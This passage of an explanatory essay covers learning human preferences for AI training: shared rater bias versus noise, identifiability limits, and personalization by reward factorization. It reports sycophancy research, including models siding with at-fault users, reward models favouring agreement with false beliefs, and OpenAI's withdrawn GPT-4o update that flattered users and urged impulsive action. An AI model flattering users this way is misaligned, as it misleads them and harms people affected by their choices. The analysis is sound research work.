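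Edelman and colleagues extend the criticism to disagreements between groups. One group may value free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants to limit harmful speech to protect people's dignity and safety. Members of each group can question the other's reasons, and some may change their minds. Preference data show only that the groups rank free speech and moderation in opposite orders, which makes moral disagreements "appear as differences in taste". A society's rejection of slavery looks like any other change of ranking in such data. Edelman and colleagues also worry about what happens if people come to see morality as something for each user to personalize.

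The two papers share two authors, so neither is fully independent support for the other. They are right about what the data omit, and recording raters' reasons would make some mistakes easier to find, such as a false belief about vaccines. But it would not show which group is right about free speech, since both groups may have accurate facts and sound reasons.

Kazeev and Phan also reject preferentism, but they argue that even coherent, locally accepted values can damage a society, and that a negotiation among people who hold such values may endorse them. In some places, for instance, people regard bribery as an ordinary way to get things done. Kazeev and Phan would train every model to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever raters prefer.

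### Taking someone else's word about right and wrong

If raters can be mistaken about ethics, a developer might ask people who know better. But many people are uneasy about taking moral advice on trust. The philosopher Robert Howell imagines an app called Google Morals, which gives the answer to any moral question a user types in. Brick (2024) explains in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* that moral testimony has pessimists and optimists too.

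Brick tested this unease on 451 people in the United States. They read about Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. A reliable friend tells her that it is. In one version Eleanor believes the friend and becomes a vegetarian, and in the other she thinks it through and reaches the same conclusion. On a five-point scale, readers felt less positive about the Eleanor who trusted her friend (2.86 against 3.60) and were less inclined to say she was being true to herself (2.50 against 3.82).

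A second study, with about 900 people, added a version in which the friend tells Eleanor how to cook meat. Readers felt equally positive about her whether she took the cooking advice on trust or looked into it. Trusting her friend about cooking made her seem less true to herself, but the drop was half as large as when she trusted her friend about morality.

This shows only that people want Eleanor to work out for herself whether eating meat is wrong. She could still be mistaken, and her friend could still know better. Brick mentions that testimony about beauty raises the same worries, so the unease doesn't separate ethics from taste either. The two differ in their stakes, because someone who misjudges a poem on a friend's word mostly affects their own reading. If eating meat is wrong, whether Eleanor stops matters more to the animals than how she made up her mind.

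### Who decides that a rater is wrong

The best reply to these arguments is that any other target requires someone to decide when the raters are wrong. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, contrast approaches that defer to moral experts with approaches that let the affected people decide. Developers could justify overruling a rater if they were certain of the moral truth, but nobody can safely claim that certainty, because reasonable people disagree about ethics and about whether it has correct answers at all. Supporters of democratic approaches hope to fill the resulting "justificatory gap", as Steingrüber and Baum call it, with a political justification, by giving everyone affected by the rules a say in them.

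In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them authority over anyone. He thinks an expert who is correct still has to answer the question "what makes you boss?" Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) objects that "because I know best", when true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us".

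Estlund's question of who may overrule a rater is a serious problem for any developer who wants to correct raters' views on abortion. But a rater can be mistaken even if nobody has the right to overrule them. The question also applies to the raters' own authority, because a company that trains on their choices has already decided whose judgment will count, and users never voted for the raters. Steingrüber and Baum stress that RLHF is only a technique for building rules into a model, and that either experts or the public could decide what goes into the data.

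A developer can also make many corrections without a moral expert, by looking up the vaccination figures, showing raters both descriptions of the treatment plan, asking them to resolve their own contradictions, and consulting the writers whose stories the model would copy. These steps may not settle disputes like the one over abortion, and the reply still applies to those.

Condorcet's jury theorem could be used to defend keeping the raters' choices as the target. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. Steingrüber and Baum think real voters almost never meet these conditions. Raters who all believe the same false figure about vaccination, for example, meet neither. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which people who favour a vote are often unsure about.

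## Why more comparisons remove noise but not a shared bias

Even if real raters rarely meet the conditions of Condorcet's theorem, some of their mistakes average out as comparisons accumulate. This kind of error is called noise. For example, a rater who is distracted one day and alert the next will not accidentally favour the same kind of answer every time. More comparisons do not remove a shared bias, which is a departure from the target in the same direction across repeated choices or across raters.

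Suppose a user has quarrelled with their sister and asks a chatbot whether to apologize. One answer says honestly that the user was in the wrong and should apologize. The other flatters the user by saying that they did nothing wrong. Raters compare the two, and the developer fits a score difference, honest minus flattering, which has two parts:

$$d = v + b$$

Here *v* is how much better the honest answer is by the target standard, and *b* is the bias, or how far the raters' choices depart from that standard. Let *v* be 0.5, so that unbiased raters would pick the honest answer 62% of the time. If the appeal of flattery shifts their choices by *b* = −1.0, then *d* is −0.5, and the Bradley–Terry model gives

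$$P(\text{honest over flattering}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(0.5)} \approx 0.38$$

### What 10,000 comparisons show

After 100 comparisons, the fitted difference probably lies between about −0.9 and −0.1. After 10,000, the range narrows to between −0.54 and −0.46. The estimate is now very precise, but it is one point below the 0.5 that the developer wanted. The width of the range reflects only noise, so the developer can't use it to detect the bias.

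When raters share a bias toward flattery, majority voting makes the mistake of choosing the flattering answer more likely. A single rater picks it 62% of the time, a majority of 11 raters picks it about 80% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it more than 99% of the time.

A smaller bias can do harm without changing the winner. If *b* were −0.3, raters would pick the honest answer 55% of the time, so a large enough vote would favor it. But the fitted difference would be 0.2 instead of 0.5, so a chatbot trained on the scores would give up honesty too readily when it conflicted with something else.

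The developer can't detect the bias from these comparisons alone. Perhaps the user did nothing wrong, the answer recommending an apology is worse by 0.5, and the raters have no bias. Then *v* is −0.5, *b* is 0, and raters again pick that answer 38% of the time. Any values of *v* and *b* that add up to −0.5 fit equally well. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, because the developer couldn't distinguish the two hypotheses with any amount of this kind of data.

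*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of how serious this problem is. Suppose two possible worlds produce exactly the same data but call for different actions. A procedure that uses only the data must behave the same way in both. If it recommends one action 70% of the time, it is right 70% of the time in one world and 30% in the other. Whatever the percentage, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, and more data from the same source won't change that. The proof still allows for other solutions, such as a reliable statement of what the person wants, an experiment that changes the conditions, or a good reason to rule out one of the worlds.

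The problem disappears if the target is what the raters like. A user might ask for a comic birthday poem about themselves and, 62% of the time, prefer the version that calls them a genius. Their enjoyment of the flattery is part of how much they like the poem, so *b* is 0 by definition and the fitted −0.5 is correct. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that comparisons identify the overall pattern of choices even when the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit it. When the raters' preferences determine the right answer, that pattern is most of what a developer needs.

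### When pooling raters helps

So far every rater has had the same bias, but pooling can help when raters' biases differ. Suppose half the raters are drawn to flattery, with a bias of −1.0, and the other half distrust it, with a bias of +1.0. The first half pick the honest answer 38% of the time and the second half 82%. Together they pick it about 60% of the time, which gives a fitted difference of 0.40, slightly less than the true 0.5 but with the right sign.

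In this example, more comparisons from the flattery-loving rater would only reinforce that rater's mistake, but comparisons from other people would correct it. A personalized model lacks that correction because it is fitted to a single rater. This doesn't matter when the user is choosing a style for their own diary, because other people's choices aren't evidence that the user is wrong.

Condorcet's theorem uses the same arithmetic as the failed vote above, but assumes each rater is right more often than not. Voting amplifies whatever the typical rater tends to do, so it helps under that assumption and does harm when a shared bias has pushed most raters' accuracy below 50%.

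The theorem also requires the raters' errors to be independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, show how much difference this makes, using a formula from survey statistics. If raters work in groups of *n*, and ρ measures how strongly judgments within a group resemble each other, the number of effectively independent raters shrinks by a factor of

$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

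With groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured ρ among people who rate chatbot answers. But companies often hire these raters through a few vendors, where they share instructions, schedules and working conditions.

Correlated errors make a group of raters less informative than its size suggests, but they don't by themselves move the average away from the target. A shared bias does move it, even when the raters work independently. Hiring raters from more vendors would fix the correlation, but it would fix the shared bias only if the new raters had different biases.

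### Biases that shift during labelling

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are mainly concerned with a bias that comes from strain on raters at work. Some raters may spend hours reading about violence, abuse or suicide, either in the conversations they compare or in separate moderation work for the same vendor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that this strain may lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

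Strain would be noise if it affected each rater at different times and in different directions, but if it usually pushed raters the same way, part of its effect would remain after averaging. Suppose raters make 20% of their comparisons under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. Across the whole dataset, a pair that would have split 50–50 now splits 53–47, which adds about 0.12 to the fitted difference. Training can magnify this small change. If β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.1, the odds of writing the comforting answer rise by a factor of about 3.3. A model that would have written the two answers equally often would then write the comforting one 77% of the time.

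All of this remains a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but report no measured effect, and most of the evidence they cite about psychological strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare answers. They say the hypothesis becomes less likely if raters' choices stay stable over time once researchers account for changes in topic, model version and instructions, or if choices do not drift within a work session. Their most direct test is whether a rater's preference for validation grows with total exposure, but it requires records that only the companies have.

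A bias that changes over time is easier to notice than a constant one, because researchers can compare a rater's choices with that rater's earlier ones. But a change in the choices doesn't show which are better. A rater who has read hundreds of messages from distressed people may be worn down, or may have learned what such people need to hear. Preferring the earlier choices means assuming that the rater's judgment got worse, which is reasonable in most cases.

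### Why behaviour alone does not separate preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing more of a person's life than a few comparisons isn't enough to solve the problem. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do.

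Armstrong and Mindermann divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. The *reward function* describes what the person wants. The *planner* covers everything that turns those wants into actions, including the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They generously assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to learn by watching.

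Even then, every possible reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. The split into *v* and *b* has the same weakness, because for any value of *v* there is a bias *b* that gives the same total.

The obvious reply is that most of these explanations are silly. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and scientists cope by choosing a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and find that some of the shortest explanations are absurd:

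- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to do the opposite of what they do, and always fails.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Each of these three adds only a few lines of code to that description. A sensible explanation needs more code, because it has to specify which mistakes people make and how large they are. In an experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

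Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but call it a conjecture. The results about program length also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. A second result doesn't need the conjecture. In the quarrel example, the sensible explanation is that the raters value honest advice and are sometimes swayed by flattery. Reversing both halves gives an explanation in which the raters value bad advice and are bad at getting it. This explanation predicts the same choices, and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs, so simplicity gives no real reason to prefer one over the other.

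Armstrong and Mindermann ask why nobody believes the reversed explanation. People constantly judge each other's mistakes and often reach the same judgment, so they must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. They can't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions* and think an AI system would need some too. A developer who fits the Bradley–Terry model and reads its scores as values has already made one, namely that raters depart from their values only at random.

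Asking the raters whether flattery swayed them would help only with a further assumption about which answers to believe. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

Later papers find similar limits under narrower conditions. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who don't always read closely and may fall back on a default, such as picking the longer answer. The paper proves that for any proposed scores and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the comparisons. A larger reward model, a better starting guess about the scores or more labels of the same kind can't remove this ambiguity.

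Knowing what kind of mistake people make may not be enough either. Many people prefer a small reward today to a larger one tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both rewards were a year away. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies agents who discount the future in ways that allow such reversals, and finds that their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their preferences to work out what would be best for them.

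Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest assuming that people choose as well as their limited time, memory and attention allow, and giving more weight to choices made after longer thought. This seems a good answer to the reversed explanation, since a shortage of time doesn't make people reliably choose what they hate. It does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, who say this sort of assumption is necessary. They also mention a related proposal, which they think would be extremely difficult to carry out in practice.

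The assumption also helps less with flattery than with haste, because a rater could think for an hour and still enjoy hearing that the user was right. More thought doesn't always improve a choice. In Wilson's study, students who analysed their reasons for liking a poster ended up less satisfied with it.

### Whether the 2025 lower bound adds anything

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate how much a biased set of raters must cost. The calculation assumes that a fixed fraction α of questions are hard and that questions arrive independently of one another. There are two possible worlds. On hard questions, raters choose the better answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. On all other questions they choose at random. A learner can ask for at most *n* comparisons and must then decide how to act, and γ is the cost of acting as if it were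 in the wrong world. Gaikwad proves that in at least one world the learner must expect to lose at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\exp(-n\,\alpha\,\kappa), \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

This minimum loss shrinks quickly as *n* grows, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, two of the values that Gaikwad proposes for simulations, the minimum falls to less than 2% of its initial value after 1,000 comparisons and is practically zero after 10,000. The formula therefore describes a shortage of data, which is a real difficulty when the hard questions are rare, rather than a bias that remains however many comparisons raters make.

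The proof also does not address a problem in the set-up. The two worlds require different actions only if the better answer to a hard question differs between them, as it does in Gaikwad's simulation design. Suppose recommending an apology is the better answer in the first world, and raters choose it 60% of the time. In the second world the other answer is better, but raters choose it only 40% of the time, so they again choose the apology 60% of the time. Raters' choices have the same probabilities in both worlds, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two worlds.

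The lower bound is still true in that case, but it greatly understates the loss, which never shrinks. The paper's second theorem, that a learner who could tell which questions were hard could find the right action by majority vote on those questions, no longer holds. The learner sees only which answer the raters chose, not whether it was the better one. Knowing which questions are hard would therefore show the developer where to distrust the raters, but not what the right answers were. The 2025 bound adds a useful point about rare questions, but it doesn't strengthen the case that some biases are permanent.

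### Evidence that raters reward agreement

The worked example assumed that flattery shifts choices. Several kinds of evidence suggest that human feedback encourages what researchers call *sycophancy*, which is agreement or flattery that pleases a user by sacrificing accuracy or good advice.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, first analysed a theoretical case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them perfectly, so noise had no effect. For prompts in which a user expresses a false belief, they compared answers that agree with answers that correct the user. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when the raters' average log-odds favour agreement.

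The average of the log-odds can favour one kind of answer when a count of wins favours the other. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 5% of the time in a tenth, perhaps because agreeing there is dangerous. The nine wins add about 1.8 to the total log-odds, and the one loss subtracts about 2.9. The average therefore favours correction, although raters leaned towards agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

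Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They added user pressure to factual questions, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

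On most prompts, these reward models favoured the truth. The experiment measured the models, not the raters who trained them, so some of the bias could come from the models' own errors. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities.

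### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

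Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. The company also ran an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of users on the old one, and the users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt "slightly off", but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

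OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This account is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. Thumbs are also ratings of single answers, not pairwise comparisons, although OpenAI lists side-by-side preferences among the things its A/B tests can measure. Still, the episode resembles the worked example. A larger A/B test would have estimated more precisely how much users liked the model and made OpenAI more confident in releasing it. The useful warning came from a few testers who judged the model by a different standard.

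### How people rate sycophantic advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both how much people like such advice and how it affects them. To check how common it was, they first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

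Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States followed. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or told them they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied the tone, with some replies sounding like a close friend and others like a machine. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, although AI had generated all the replies.

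In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was instructed to treat the actions of half the participants as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and those of the other half as the opposite (the instructions are in an earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Participants then rated how right they had been, how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, and what they thought of the advice. The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing chatbot compared with the critical one, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

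| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they were | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to make amends, and they trusted its source more. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

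The experiments had no neutral condition because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore come from a dislike of being scolded rather than a liking for flattery. Each participant also rated only one reply, so the results don't give the size of *b* in a pairwise comparison. Apart from the messages, Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, not whether they reconciled.

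The live chat is also limited as evidence of error because the conflicts were deliberately ambiguous and nobody established who was at fault. The critical chatbot blamed its users whatever they had done, so some may have become more willing to apologize for something that wasn't their fault. The imagined conflicts are better evidence because the Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

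The forum's verdict is also a pooled judgment and could be wrong. Cheng and colleagues checked that their finding about the 11 models held up when they used judgments from online workers instead. The strangers on the forum have their own biases, but they have no stake in the quarrel, so they have less reason to want the writer to be innocent. Pooling helps most when it adds people who don't share the bias.

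### Between style and ethics

Letting each user choose a personality would solve sycophancy if it were only a matter of style. It can look that way because some users enjoy warmth, praise and reassurance that others find irritating. OpenAI's first post about the withdrawn update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the fault as a problem with the chatbot's default personality and added that a single default could not suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

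The experiment on tone suggests otherwise. Participants' sense of being right and their willingness to repair the conflict depended on whether the reply said they had behaved well, with no significant difference between replies that sounded like a friend and those that sounded like a machine. A user can judge the tone because they know whether they enjoy being addressed warmly. But they can't judge whether they wronged their sister by what they enjoy hearing, and the sister, who has to live with the result, has no say in the rating.

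A chatbot could therefore give the honest answer in whatever tone the user likes. But a comparison records a choice between whole answers. If the warmer answers in the data are also the ones that excuse the user, a reward model fitted to the user's choices can learn to reward the excuses along with the warmth.

Some users who prefer to be excused are getting what they want. A person who comes home from a quarrel and wants only to be comforted isn't making a mistake by choosing the comforting answer. But many of the participants seem to have wanted an impartial opinion. They often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and in the live study Cheng and colleagues found such descriptions about equally common whichever chatbot people had used. People who think they are getting an impartial opinion when the chatbot is only repeating their own are mistaken by their own standards.

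The user who had the quarrel is also the person most likely to misjudge answers about it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophantic models when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the user's false belief will favour answers that confirm it. They have not tested this. Personalized models are usually trained on comparisons collected this way, with each user choosing among answers to their own questions.

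## How well comparisons capture one person's taste

The main problem in learning one user's taste is a shortage of data. A reward model usually needs thousands of comparisons, but few users will answer more than a few dozen questions. Researchers make up the difference with data from other users. People's tastes seem to vary in a limited number of ways, so a developer can learn those ways from many people and then ask a new user only enough questions to find out how much each one matters to them.

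### A short list of weights for each user

Researchers call this method reward factorization. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write a user's score for an answer as a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_1 f_1(x,y) + w_2 f_2(x,y) + \dots + w_K f_K(x,y)$$

Each *f* measures one feature of answer *y* to prompt *x*, in the same way for every user. Each user has their own weights *w*.

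Suppose a writing assistant measures two features, plainness and humour. A user who likes plain writing and dislikes jokes has weights of 1.2 and −0.8. This user compares two paragraphs, and the first is plainer by 1 and funnier by 0.5. The difference in score is

$$1.2 \times 1 + (-0.8) \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

and the Bradley–Terry model turns 0.8 into a 69% chance of picking the first paragraph. A second user cares little about plainness and loves jokes, with weights of 0.2 and 1.0. The difference for this user is 0.7, so they pick the same paragraph 67% of the time, mostly for the joke that the first user would rather do without.

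Developers don't have to name the features in advance. They start with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Most cells are empty because each user has judged only some of the pairs. They then look for a small set of features and weights that together reproduce the filled cells. Shenfeld and colleagues get a rough solution from singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a large table with a few patterns. They then adjust the features and weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A neural network learns to compute the features from the text, so it can also compute them for answers that no user has seen.

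The solution is not unique. If every feature doubled and every weight halved, all the scores would stay the same, and developers can blend the features in many other ways without changing a prediction. A learned weight of 1.2 therefore doesn't show that a user cares about plainness, since the feature it multiplies may mix plainness, brevity and something that has no name. This is another failure of identifiability, but it doesn't matter if the developer only wants to predict choices.

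When a new user arrives, the features are already fixed and only the weights are unknown. The developer looks for the weights that minimize

$$\sum -\log P(\text{chosen over rejected}) \;+\; \frac{c}{2}\sum_k w_k^2$$

The first part is the usual penalty for surprising choices. The second part keeps the weights near zero unless the user's choices support larger ones. Without this second part, a user who always picked the plainer paragraph would get an infinite weight on plainness. Suppose plainness is the only feature, the paragraphs always differ by 1, and *c* is 0.5. One choice of the plainer paragraph gives a weight of about 0.7, and ten in a row give about 2.1.

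Pulling all of a new user's weights towards zero amounts to assuming that they have no preferences. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, and pull only the deviation towards zero. For a user who has answered two questions, the model then predicts roughly the average person's taste, which is usually a better guess than no preferences.

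Lee, Kweon and colleagues add that a single best estimate of a user's preferences doesn't show how uncertain it is. The basic method gives equally definite weights to a user who chooses the formal answer five times in a row and to one whose five choices are inconsistent. Their method instead represents each user by a range of possible preferences, which narrows as choices accumulate. Training then relies less on predictions that are still uncertain.

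### Choosing what to ask

Both users would probably pick the first paragraph in the example, so that comparison would do little to tell them apart. A better one would offer two equally plain paragraphs, with one scoring 1 higher on humor. The first user would pick the funnier paragraph 31% of the time, and the second user would pick it 73% of the time.

Shenfeld and colleagues automate this. After each answer, their program fits the weights again and works out what the answers so far have left uncertain. It keeps a running total,

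$$H = \sum p(1-p)\,d\,d^{\top} + cI$$

where *d* lists the feature differences in a past question and *p* is the predicted chance that the user picks the first option. The last term comes from the pull towards zero and gives every direction the same small starting value. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the model expects an even split and falls to about 0.05 when it is 95% sure, because an answer the model could foresee teaches it little. If every question so far was about plainness, *H* is large for plainness and small for humour. The program then looks for the direction in which *H* is smallest and generates two answers that differ along it, which in this case means that one is funnier. Shenfeld and colleagues find that 10 to 20 such questions are enough to fit a user's weights.

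Another approach plans the whole questionnaire before the user answers anything. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) choose the set of questions with the most Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the answers will narrow down the weights. Fisher information depends on the user's weights, which are still unknown, so they assume the user is equally likely to pick any option.

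In a test of the method, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for a user who wanted a particular style, such as noir or watercolour. It repeatedly chose the best of four images, and the fitted weights predicted about 60% of the choices not used in the fitting, against 25% for guessing. Accuracy stayed near that level with fewer questions but fell when the program picked questions at random. No people took part, and a language model following a written description of a style is probably more consistent than a person consulting their own taste. The calculation would be the same for moral choices.

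### How often people repeat their choices

A program can't find a more definite preference than the user has, however well it chooses its questions. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, asked 76 people aged 3 to 99 to rank four sets of eight pictures from least to most favourite. The sets contained paintings and photographs of landscapes and faces. Two weeks later, the same people ranked the pictures again.

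Undergraduates were the most stable group, and even they moved each picture by an average of 1.1 places. Adults over 30 moved each picture by 1.2 places, elderly people by 1.7 and children aged three to six by 2.1. Two random rankings would differ by an average of 2.6 places per picture.

A ranking of eight pictures implies a choice in each of 28 pairs. Pugach and colleagues did not report how many of those choices changed, but a standard inequality relates the measure of disagreement they did report to the number of reversed pairs. It implies that undergraduates kept between 69% and 85% of their choices. People may be less stable when they judge the 28 pairs separately, because they can then make circular choices, which a ranking prevents.

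Pugach and colleagues collect some results from other researchers who measured stability with ratings. When students rated the attractiveness of faces twice, a week apart, the correlation was 0.74, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For nine adults judging simple shapes, it was about 0.6 to 0.7 over five months. People don't seem to repeat their choices just because they remember them. In studies Pugach and colleagues cite, people with dementia remembered the pictures much worse than healthy people of the same age, but ranked most kinds of picture about as consistently.

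Instability in a user's choices limits held-out accuracy, but a model can still predict those choices more often than the user repeats them. If a user picks the plain paragraph 69% of the time, a model that always predicts the plain paragraph will be right 69% of the time, while the user will give the same answer twice only 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31² ≈ 0.57).

### How much of a person's taste is shared

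In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what five people thought of 477 paintings, about half of them abstract. Each person had scored every painting from 0 to 10 for beauty and again for how much they liked it. An image-recognition network turned each painting into 2,048 numbers. Bethi and colleagues trained models on 140 paintings of each kind, abstract and non-abstract, and tested them on the rest.

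The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. The first three columns of results come from models trained on ratings, and the last from models trained on pairs of paintings.

| Judgment | Average of all five raters | One rater, from own ratings | One rater, from the other four's ratings | One rater, from own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, beauty | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
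| Abstract, liking | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Representational, beauty | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Representational, liking | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The models predicted the group's average opinion much better than any individual's. Bethi and colleagues conclude that predicting individual opinions was not feasible with their data. They suggest this was because the ratings were noisy, 140 paintings were too few to learn one person's taste, and tastes differ. The experiment can't separate these causes, because nobody rated the same painting twice.

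For the beauty of representational paintings, the average of the other four raters predicted a person's ratings better than that person's own earlier ratings did. Averaging four people removes much of the noise, and here that improved the prediction more than ignoring the fifth person's distinctive taste harmed it. For liking, a person's own earlier ratings were the better predictor for both kinds of painting. This fits Kant's view that people expect agreement about beauty but not about what they find agreeable, though five raters are far too few to establish it.

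The model in the last column was trained on pairs that Bethi and colleagues derived from the ratings; no rater compared two paintings directly. They counted a painting rated 7 as preferred to one rated 5, and dropped ties. Pairs made this way never contradict one another, though real choices can. The experiment therefore tests how much is lost by keeping only the order of the ratings. The loss was small for the average opinion of representational paintings, where the model trained on ten pairs per painting came within 5–10% of the one trained on the ratings themselves.

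To test whether real comparisons save time, Bethi and colleagues asked seven people to rate ten paintings and make ten comparisons. They kept the results of the five whose answers varied enough to be useful. A comparison took 10.71 seconds on average and a rating took 27.28. Five people are too few for a reliable estimate, and a comparison carries less information than a rating. By the researchers' calculation, five ratings for each of 1,000 paintings would take about 38 hours. Five comparisons per painting would take 15 hours, but ten would take 30, so most of the time saving disappears if the model needs ten. The participants also agreed with one another less when they compared paintings than when they rated them.

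A much larger study suggests that the amount of shared taste depends on what people are judging. Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2025), in *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, collected 401,403 ratings from 4,835 people in ten countries. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how pleasant they found rectangles, curved lines, pairs of colours, and pairs of notes played together or in sequence. The researchers mapped what people in each country liked within each of these categories, then correlated the maps between countries.

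People in different countries agreed closely about rectangles and colours, with a correlation of 0.84 for each, and about curves, with 0.77. The correlation was only 0.28 for harmony and 0.25 for melody. People in different countries liked different pitches but largely agreed on which intervals between notes sounded pleasant (0.78), so the result for harmony depends on which of these is compared. Some visual preferences also differed. Japanese participants liked straight lines, while French participants liked them less than any other line they saw.

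Where countries disagreed, people within each country also tended to give less consistent results. Lee, Van Geert and colleagues say this could mean noisier judgments or more variety in personal taste. Personal taste can also vary a lot when countries agree closely, because each map averages the ratings of many people. The painting study found the same pattern on a small scale, where the average was predictable even though individuals were not.

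### Predicting individual users' choices

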